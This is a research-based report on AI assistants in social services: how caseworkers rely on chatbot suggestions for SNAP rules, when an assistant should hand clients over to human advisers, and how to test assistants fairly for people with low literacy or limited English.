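In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and many other programs but don't decide who gets benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A control group of 31 saw no AI suggestions, while the other 94 saw one with every question.

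The questions were designed to be hard. GPT-4 drafted them around errors that government auditors find in SNAP cases, and at least two SNAP auditors confirmed each answer. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. A client over 60 could, but a younger adult without a disability could not.

The researchers also controlled how often the suggestions were right. They collected correct and incorrect chatbot answers and showed each caseworker a mix that was 53% to 100% accurate, so the results don't depend on how accurate chatbots were in 2025.

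| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Guessing at random would score 20% to 25%. Even poor suggestions helped a little on average, and the best ones added 27 points.

The averages don't show how wrong suggestions affected accuracy. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion and others saw a right one or none. On these questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 38% to just under 20%. The next table divides the 35 questions by difficulty. Its last column, calculated from the other three, shows how often suggestions would have to be right for caseworkers to do better with them than without them.

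| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by 60%, which the researchers round to two-thirds. Correct suggestions raised accuracy there by only about 10 points, because most caseworkers already knew the answer. On hard questions, most caseworkers would have been wrong anyway, so wrong suggestions could do little harm. A tool for caseworkers might therefore help more if it made no suggestions on routine questions, though four easy questions are too few to rely much on the 81%.

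The caseworkers' catch rate, as defined for the formula in the first section, was about one in five. It may have been somewhat higher, since a caseworker could reject a wrong suggestion and then pick another wrong answer. One in five is below the 30% that the invented example assumed for Group B, the people who read with difficulty and have nobody to ask. The caseworkers' questions were much harder than most, but the result is a reason not to assume that a professional will catch an error the client missed.

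### Why they also ignored good advice

Caseworkers who saw the most accurate chatbot suggestions scored 76%, though they could have scored at least 96% by copying them. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, then started to lag behind. Even with perfect suggestions, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right.

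Caseworkers probably accepted bad suggestions and rejected good ones because they couldn't tell the two apart. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following it about 70% of the time, and they did not agree significantly more often with good chatbots than with bad ones. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better.

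The researchers think ignored good advice will be the larger problem as chatbots improve. This is plausible, since a chatbot that is right 95% of the time gives 19 good suggestions for every bad one. But if an agency simply told caseworkers to trust the chatbot more, the caseworkers' average score would rise, and they would also pass on nearly all of the chatbot's mistakes.

The experiment leaves out much of what caseworkers do. Each question included the relevant facts, but real clients often omit them, and a good caseworker's main advantage may be knowing what to ask. Participants didn't have to write prompts, and SNAP experts had picked the most helpful correct suggestions and the most plausible wrong ones. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, although they didn't score significantly worse than the others. The researchers measured how well participants answered questions,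 not whether any client got benefits.

Open questions are harder for chatbots too. A chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when the researchers asked them without answer options.

### Nava's chatbot and Caddy in daily use

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% used it, averaging 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. The evaluation's headline figure, a 40% improvement in accuracy, comes from a separate experiment in which researchers set the chatbot's accuracy. The pilot's results on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier were inconclusive.

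Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons caseworkers did not use the chatbot. Some forgot about it or already knew the answer. Others worried about outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer, which is reasonable given how often the rules on refugees changed in 2025.

Caseworkers also made the chatbot's answers easier to use, in two ways that a multiple-choice test can't measure. The answers averaged a 10th to 12th grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade, so many clients would have needed someone to explain them. The chatbot could also translate, but caseworkers improved on its translations with their knowledge of clients' languages and cultures.

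Citizens Advice offices in Greater Manchester worked with a British government AI team to develop Caddy, which drafts answers for advisers. An adviser enters a question about a client's case, and Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance. A second person, a supervisor, then edits the draft and approves or rejects it. *Introducing Caddy*, the government team's documentation, explains that the adviser sees the answer only after this review.

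The early results were encouraging. According to the government's case study, *Caddy*, 80% of answers were good enough to pass on without changes, and the process took about four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results cover more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. These are advisers' own judgments, which may be unreliable, since the Los Angeles caseworkers' judgments of their chatbot were nearly useless.

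Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* takes the 80% approval rate to mean that Caddy was right eight times out of ten. That is true only if supervisors rarely make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they approve 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. An approval rate of 80% would then mean that Caddy was right about 73% of the time, and about 14% of the approved answers would be wrong. Citizens Advice could find the real figure by having specialists answer a sample of the same questions without seeing Caddy's drafts.

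Approval also takes supervisors' time, and the shortage of experienced supervisors was the reason for building Caddy. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and in March 2025 Citizens Advice was considering letting experienced staff do this. It also hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that might eventually go straight to clients. Even a vetted answer can be wrong for a client who has left out a relevant detail, and Caddy already did worse on vague questions.

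### When people do catch the AI's mistakes

Reviewers did better with AI in a trial based on debt cases in Los Angeles. If someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the company that sued can ask for a default judgment. The court still has to check the company's papers, such as whether the debt is too old and whether the company has shown that it owns the debt. Staff have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that recommends an answer for each legal requirement and quotes the evidence, with a link to the original page (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

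Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes, then had up to ten minutes per case. Students using the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and worked 26% faster. Accuracy on the date of the last payment, which determines whether a debt is too old, rose from 78% to 88%. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

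Users can also like an AI tool that leaves the quality of their work unchanged. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool in Colorado that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits. All eight officials who tried it found it useful. But reviewers who didn't know which questions involved AI rated those questions no better on average than the others, and the officials saved only about four seconds per case, which could easily be chance. The officials did review the drafts properly, using only 22% of them unchanged, and the reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the originals.

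Several differences might explain why the law students caught more mistakes than the Los Angeles caseworkers. The students could compare a date in the assistant's answer with the date in the court papers, but the caseworkers saw a fluent explanation of a rule and had no manual to check it against. The students had also just been trained on the exact requirements and had minutes for each case, while the caseworkers typically spent under 40 seconds on each question.

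Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to protect caseworkers from wrong suggestions. Many were misled even on the easy questions, which three-quarters of the control group answered correctly. The ability to check an answer probably matters more. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to rely too much on AI when its explanations let them check its advice against evidence. They suggest looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they could find it themselves.

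A benefits tool could imitate this by showing the relevant passage from the state's manual, with its date, next to each answer. This would help a caseworker spot an outdated age limit. It would help less with a missing exception, because an accurately quoted rule can still be the wrong one for the client.

### When to hand someone over

An assistant's own uncertainty is an unreliable guide to when it should hand a case to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) finds that some models make decisions they should leave to a human, while others hand over decisions they could have handled. Training a model to reason about its uncertainty and the consequences of mistakes largely fixed this in the researchers' tests. But a charity using a commercial model may be unable to retrain it, so the charity also needs fixed rules for when a person takes over. Four triggers follow from the errors and losses described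 in earlier sections.

| Trigger | Why a person should step in | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline is close | A late request can end benefits during an appeal or lose an immigration case | Someone who can help file in time |
| The person has received a denial or cutoff notice | The right remedy depends on the notice, and the person may already be losing money | A benefits adviser who can read the notice |
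| The answer depends on immigration status | The same advice can be safe for one person and disastrous for another | An immigration lawyer or other authorized adviser |
| The person seems confused | They may act on a misunderstanding of a correct answer | Someone who speaks their language and has time to talk |

Applying the triggers takes some judgment. Someone who asks "When is my report due?" is asking about a deadline but may only need a date. Confusion is the hardest to detect, because a person who has misunderstood may just write "ok thanks". The assistant could ask what they plan to do next and by when, then offer a human helper if the reply doesn't match the advice.

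Before passing someone to a human helper, the assistant should tell them the deadline and the simplest safe step, such as requesting a hearing in writing that day, in case the helper doesn't call in time. It should also ask permission before sharing anything about immigration status, because someone who fears it will reach immigration officials may otherwise abandon the conversation and the claim.

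### What to pass on

People passed to a human helper shouldn't have to tell their whole story again, particularly if they found it hard to write the first time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an AI system pass on the original request word for word, what it has tried, why it is handing over and what it suggests doing next. The helper needs the exact words because the assistant may have misunderstood them, and a summary would hide the mistake.

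For the woman in Kansas, the note might record that she is 58, that her hours have dropped from 30 to 15 and that she can take calls after six. It should separate what she said from what the assistant inferred, and include a photo of any notice she has received. A helper could then start with what is missing, such as whether she has a health problem that exempts her from the work rules.

It is less clear that the note should include the assistant's suggested answer. An assistant will often refer the questions it is most likely to get wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76. When people saw its two most likely answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but not on the others. On those, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Giving people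 smaller parts of the task without showing them the model's answers didn't seem to cause this problem.

The helper eventually needs to know what the assistant told the client. Citizens Advice reports that more and more people use and trust language models for financial advice. A client who trusted the assistant's answer may want to know why the helper disagrees, and a helper who has seen that answer can explain what it got wrong. One solution is to show the helper the facts and documents first, and the assistant's answer only after the helper has written down their own answer.

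A person's language preference can easily get lost in the handover. If someone has been writing in Haitian Creole, a call back in English doesn't help her. The note should give her preferred language and keep her original words next to the translation, so that an interpreter can spot a change like the "I" that became "we" in the Afghan woman's asylum case. According to New Jersey State Policy Lab, state law requires agencies that serve the public directly to offer interpretation, so an assistant there could request an interpreter before the call. For a person who struggles to read in any language, the helper should call instead of sending a message.

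### Who answers, and how many people they can help

A helper who can't see the case can do little more than explain the rules. When New York added live chat to Wanda, its assistant for the WIC food program, state staff had no access to the systems they needed and often had to refer people to a local office. Those people would have had to explain their problem a third time, after telling Wanda and a state worker. Code for America, which worked on the pilot, reports that the state decided to improve the chatbot instead of relying on live chat.

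In Propel's test of an assistant for people with missing SNAP deposits, staff contacted anyone the assistant couldn't help, so people didn't have to search for help themselves. Guarino explains that the company kept the test small partly so that staff could handle these cases by hand. He doesn't report how many there were, which is what another organization would most need to know to plan its own service.

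The cost of human help at full scale depends heavily on the share of chat users who need it. About 200,000 Propel users have a deposit interrupted each month. If 53% of them used the chat, as in the test, and 5% of those needed 20 minutes with a person, Propel would have 5,300 cases a month, enough work for about 15 staff who each spend 120 hours a month on cases. If 20% needed a person, Propel would need about 59 staff.

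Waits can also grow much faster than the number of referrals. Suppose a charity's assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, and four advisers help the people it refers. Each case takes 20 minutes on average, so the advisers can help at most 96 people in an eight-hour day. The waits in this table come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that people call at random times, some cases take much longer than others, and nobody hangs up.

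| Share referred | People per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60 | Average wait of 4 minutes |
| 8% | 80 | Average wait of 20 minutes |
| 9% | 90 | Average wait of 69 minutes |
| 10% | 100 | Backlog grows by 4 people a day |
| 15% | 150 | Backlog grows by 54 people a day |

At 15%, more than 1,000 people would be waiting after 20 working days, and a new caller would wait about 11 working days. Someone with ten days to request a hearing would miss the deadline before reaching a helper. In practice many callers would give up, which would shorten the queue. The first to give up would probably include people who can't make calls at work or are running out of phone credit.

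The charity could help the most urgent callers without hiring anyone. If 20 of the 150 people referred each day had a deadline within two weeks, the advisers could take them first and still help 76 others. If good handover notes cut the average case from 20 minutes to 15, the same advisers could help 128 people a day, and the backlog at a 10% referral rate would disappear.

Each additional referral also lengthens the wait, which makes the other referrals less useful. When the queue for advisers is full, the assistant should attempt more of the low-risk questions itself and save the advisers for cases where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

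### People who never ask for a person

A button that connects people to a human mainly helps those who already suspect they need one. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to press it, and others may be embarrassed or expect another hour on hold. Organizations can reach some of these people by looking for signs of trouble. Propel's app detected when an expected deposit hadn't arrived and offered a help chat before the person asked. Nearly half of those offered the chat still didn't use it.

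Courts can protect some people who don't respond when they are sued. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that it should have refused 4% and reduced the amount in 10%. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, and they estimate that more than a thousand judgments a year may be wrong. If the court caught these errors itself, people would benefit without having to understand a summons or find an adviser. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court to test whether their assistant helps in practice.

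Neither approach would reach a woman who never applied for SNAP because an assistant told her she didn't qualify. The charity in the example could ask people told they don't qualify for permission to have an adviser check the answer. If 50 people a day agreed and each check took five minutes, the four advisers would spend about an eighth of their time on it. They should read each person's facts before the assistant's conclusion, and call the person if something important is missing.

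## How to test assistants for the people most at risk

Five kinds of test could show how well assistants serve people who read poorly or speak little English. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-scored questions | How often answers to clear questions are wrong | Everything the user does |
| Paired prompts | Whether wording changes the quality of answers | Whether people understand the answers |
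| Simulated clients | Whether the assistant asks for missing facts | How real people would reply |
| Trials with real participants | Whether people notice errors and choose the right action | What happens months later |
| Follow-up of real claims and cases | Who gets the money or keeps the home, and which mistakes get corrected | Where things went wrong, unless researchers also have the conversations |

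Expert-scored questions are easy to reuse, but good ones take a lot of work to write. Majithia and colleagues avoided most of that work by having a model write the questions in CitizenQuery-UK. With almost no extra work, they could publish accuracy by the imaginary askers' education, digital literacy and income. Low accuracy for people with little schooling would be a useful warning, but high accuracy would prove less because the model may be wrong about how such people write.

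Vals AI acknowledges that its SNAP test has too few questions about immigration and a disproportionate share about California and New York. Testers could ask legal aid and benefits offices what their clients with limited English want to know, then include enough questions on those topics.

### The same facts in different words

A paired-prompt test gives an assistant the same question in two or more wordings. For the woman in Kansas, one version might be "Must a SNAP recipient aged 58 report a reduction in working hours from 30 to 15 per week?" and another might be "im 58 they cut my hours 30 to 15 do i gotta tell food stamps". Both versions have the same right answer, so if the assistant does better on the formal versions across hundreds of pairs, the wording is probably the reason.

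*The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (Sapru, 2026) used this method to test search systems for benefits rules. Sapru wrote each of 25 questions in both official and everyday language, then checked whether each system put a correct rule among its top five results. BM25, a common keyword search method, succeeded with all 25 official versions but only 11 of the everyday ones. It failed on basic questions, such as whether a family's income was low enough for food assistance. The everyday versions used words like "food stamps" and "daycare", which often don't appear in official rules.

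Adding a short list that matched everyday words to official terms raised the total from 11 to 20. The list would probably help less with real questions, since it came from the same process as the test questions. All the systems matched words rather than meanings. Many current assistants search by meaning, and any leading model can link "food stamps" to SNAP, so their gap is probably much smaller. Sapru proposes that a large gap should block an assistant's release. This is a good rule, but an agency would need far more than 25 pairs to apply it, because with 25 a single question moves the result by four percentage points.

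Paired prompts also need a control, because models often change their answers when nothing important has changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It did so 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence, so there was little sign that gender itself mattered. When they applied this control to an earlier medical study of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The same method found clear gender bias when a model matched biographies to occupations, so the control doesn't hide every bias.

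In a benefits test, the control could be a second formal wording of each question. Testers should also compare how many answers are right instead of how many change, since some changes are improvements.

Paired test prompts can differ in ways the testers didn't intend. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of paired prompts in which one scenario had no typos when the person was a white man and five when the person was a Native American woman. Simplifying a prompt can also remove a fact. Zhou and colleagues checked only a sample of their non-native English prompts for missing facts. In a benefits test, testers should check every pair, because dropping "per month" can change the right answer.

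The wording of test questions may affect which model scores best. When Lou and Shin added typos, or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery, to 100 law exam questions, the ranking of the three models they tested changed. With so few questions, chance could explain this, but a charity choosing an assistant should compare models on messages like those its clients send.

Pairs can also test how assistants handle missing facts. *LexPilot* contains 432 pairs of legal consultations based on real Chinese judgments. In each pair, one version is complete and the other leaves out details that the outcome depends on. Models could ask a simulated client for the missing details, but their outcome predictions still scored about 24% lower on average than with the complete version.

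### Simulated clients are too easy

Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 to play SNAP clients because the model followed its instructions with 99.89% fidelity, but that score doesn't show that it behaved like a confused person.

In the published conversation about leftover SNAP money in Missouri, the simulated client's brief was itself unrealistic because it listed points that a good answer should cover, including which rule Missouri uses. The client didn't reveal the rule, but it sent five groups of precise follow-up questions, such as whether a declined payment counts as activity. Few people who had struggled through the assistant's long first answer would ask that. A real client might just write "so can i still use it?", leaving the assistant to work out what else she needed to know.

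Simulated clients generally make assistants look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to an AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to be more polite and to give more information at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

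Simulated clients also represent some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real customers on 18 shopping tasks of varying difficulty. At a given level of difficulty, an AI agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real ones by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English. Results also depended on which model played the customer. On a larger set of tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with one model and 75.9% with another.

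A model told to act like a weak reader still reads too well to stand in for one. For *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six models to take reading tests as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader would. Real pupils in grades four to six got 69% of the answers right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did. Limiting how much of the text a model could use made its results more realistic. But an adult reading a benefits letter may struggle for other reasons, such as worry or limited English.

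Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, gives a plausible explanation for such failures, using chart reading as the example. A model playing someone with low literacy imitates descriptions of difficulty without having the difficulty itself. People who can't read a chart rarely write about the experience, so models have few examples of the mistakes these readers make. Panda considers simulated readers suitable for early design work but not for final evaluation.

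Simulated people may also be a poor test of explanations. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), simulated students with a misconception responded almost identically whether or not the feedback addressed their mistake. Suppose a simulated client "believes" that people with savings can't get SNAP. If it changes its mind after talking to the assistant, that is weak evidence that the explanation would convince a real person.

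Simulated clients are still a cheap way to find obvious failures, though a failed test is more informative than a passed one. If an assistant gives travel advice to a patient, articulate simulated client without asking about her immigration history, it will probably make the same mistake with everyone else.

### An AI judge can hide a gap between groups

The AI judge that grades answers for Vals AI agreed with experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria. The experts thought the answers met 82 of the criteria, but the judge marked 15 of those as unmet. It also passed 7 of the 40 criteria that the experts had marked as unmet.

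Such errors can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose answers to Group A truly meet 80% of the criteria and answers to Group B meet 70%. With these error rates, the judge's scores would be about 69% and 62%, shrinking the gap from ten points to about six. The judge's scores could also show a gap where none exists, for example if it marks down short, plain answers. To check for this, experts would have to grade a sample of answers from every group. The 124 criteria came from only 20 answers, which is far too few for that check.

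### Measures that show who is doing badly

An average can improve while the people most at risk get worse answers. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Share of questions | Right answers, old version | Right answers, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 90% | 85% | 88% |
| Limited English | 10% | 55% | 45% |
| Everyone | 100% | 82% | 83.7% |

An agency that looked only at the bottom row would release the new version.

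In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans overall. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, 39.4% with speakers of African American English, and 33.4% with speakers of African American English aged 55 and over. The last figure is uncertain because that group had only 22 people. The gap also doesn't prove that the agent treated anyone worse. When the researchers reviewed 45 failed conversations with real customers, they attributed most of the failures to the customer, who might have misunderstood the task or done only part of it. But customers who can't get a refund are still harmed, even if the mistake was theirs.

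A test should report the error rate for each group and highlight the highest one. Testers need to choose the groups in advance and collect enough answers for each. If an assistant were 80% accurate for everyone and testers collected 50 answers for each of ten groups, the lowest-scoring group would typically score about 71% by chance alone.

Testers also need to weight errors by severity. Suppose that Assistant X makes 20 errors in 100 answers. Two of them each lead a family like the one in the SNAP example to go a year without applying, which costs the family $7,620. The other 18 send people to a closed office, at a cost of $20 each. Assistant Y makes 30 errors in 100 answers, all of the $20 kind. X is more accurate, but its errors cost $15,600 in total, compared with $600 for Y's.

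Vals AI plans to classify its questions by their stakes, which would be a good start. Testers can't weight every error in dollars, since money doesn't capture what deportation means to a family. Advisers and their clients could instead agree on a few levels of harm and decide how many minor errors equal one serious error.

Trials with people can also measure the catch rate and how often people act correctly. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time for Groups A and B. People in Group A act correctly after 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while people in Group B act correctly after 60% and 10%, respectively. In total, 72% of Group A and 50% of Group B would act correctly.

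To measure how often people catch an assistant's mistakes, researchers can ask them whether they believe an answer and what they would do next. A good assistant may make too few mistakes for this test, so researchers may have to plant some. Planting mistakes is acceptable in invented cases if researchers explain it afterward, but not in someone's own claim.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time for fluent speakers and 75% of the time for people with limited English. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers they need from each group is then roughly

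n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

This assumes the answers are independent. They won't be if each person asks several questions, because someone who writes unclearly will tend to get worse answers each time. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of answers needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions per person and r is the correlation between answers to the same person. With five questions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4.

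| Questions per person | Answers needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1,540 | 308 |
| 10 | 2,090 | 209 |
| 20 | 3,190 | 160 |

Asking each participant more questions reduces the number of people a test needs to recruit, but each extra question helps less, and people who find reading tiring may give up before the twentieth. Five questions each is a reasonable compromise.

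A test with an unreliable judge needs many more answers. If a judge with the error rates above graded whole answers as right or wrong, the five-point difference would look like about three points. The test would then need about 3,350 answers per group, even if the answers were independent.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of their groups, and each person did four tasks. If the results of one person's tasks have a correlation of 0.1, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more. Many smaller gaps would still matter to people who depend on the answers.

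### A trial with benefits and legal aid clients

A full trial could compare the usual help, an assistant alone, and an assistant that hands people over to a human adviser. This would show whether the assistant improves on what people have now and whether adding the adviser is worth the cost.

Legal aid and benefits offices could recruit participants from among the people who call or visit. Online panels would miss many of the people most at risk, and Seshadri and colleagues included only people who described themselves as at least proficient in English. The trial would need three groups: native speakers who read poorly, people with limited English who read well in another language, and people with neither difficulty. A short, private reading exercise would identify weak readers better than asking about their schooling. Interpreters would have to be available from the first conversation.

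Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study gave consent by reading the instructions and choosing to take part. That wouldn't work for people who read with difficulty. Staff should explain the trial aloud in the person's own language, make clear that refusing won't affect anyone's benefits or case, and ask the person to describe what they are agreeing to. The researchers should keep what people say about their immigration status separate from their names, and explain who could see it.

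Every participant should get the same payment, perhaps $50, whichever kind of help they receive. Before paying them, the organizers would have to check whether the money could count as income and reduce their benefits.

Anyone with a deadline in the next two weeks should go straight to an adviser and stay out of the trial. The researchers would randomly assign everyone else to one of the three kinds of help. Nobody should lose access to help they would otherwise have had, so people assigned to an assistant could still call the agency or see an adviser. Some people assigned to the usual help will use ChatGPT anyway, so the researchers should ask everyone what they used.

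The main measure would be whether each person took the right action within 30 days, such as sending in a late report instead of reapplying. An expert who didn't know which help the person had received would decide what the right action was after a full interview with them. With permission, the researchers would also check agency and court records after three months and a year. They should also contact people who never applied, since those people wouldn't appear in the records.

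To detect a rise in correct actions from 50% to 60%, the trial would need about 390 people for each kind of help within each group, or about 490 if a fifth drop out. With three kinds of help and three groups, that comes to roughly 4,400 people. Paying each person $50 would cost $220,000. A charity could start with one group and two kinds of help, which would need fewer than 1,000 people.

The trial must also protect people from bad advice. An adviser should read each conversation with the assistant within one working day and call anyone whom a wrong answer could seriously harm. About 2,900 people would use an assistant, so reading the conversations at ten minutes each would take roughly 490 hours.

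These calls would prevent some of the harm the trial is trying to measure. To avoid undercounting it, the researchers could ask all participants what they plan to do before an adviser reads the conversation. If the assistant's advice would have led someone to miss a deadline, the researchers would count that as a failure even if the adviser then prevents it. An independent committee should review these cases every week and have the power to stop the trial.

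### Testing again when rules or models change

Test results can go out of date quickly. Majithia and colleagues warn that their reference answers will become outdated as British policies change, and SNAP amounts change every October. Simpson and colleagues found that models can also change without notice.

An agency could not repeat a trial with 4,400 people after every change, but it could run several hundred paired prompts overnight. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI agents, using simulators for broad comparisons and then giving real people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. In a benefits office, experts would first correct any reference answers that a new rule had made wrong. If accuracy then fell by more than a set amount for any group, the agency would keep the old version or stop the assistant from answering questions on the affected topics.

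A new model, a new language or a major change in the law would justify another test with about 300 people from each group. If a rule takes effect before the agency can finish testing, as might happen with Medicaid's work requirements in January 2027, the assistant should give people the official notice and refer their questions to an adviser.
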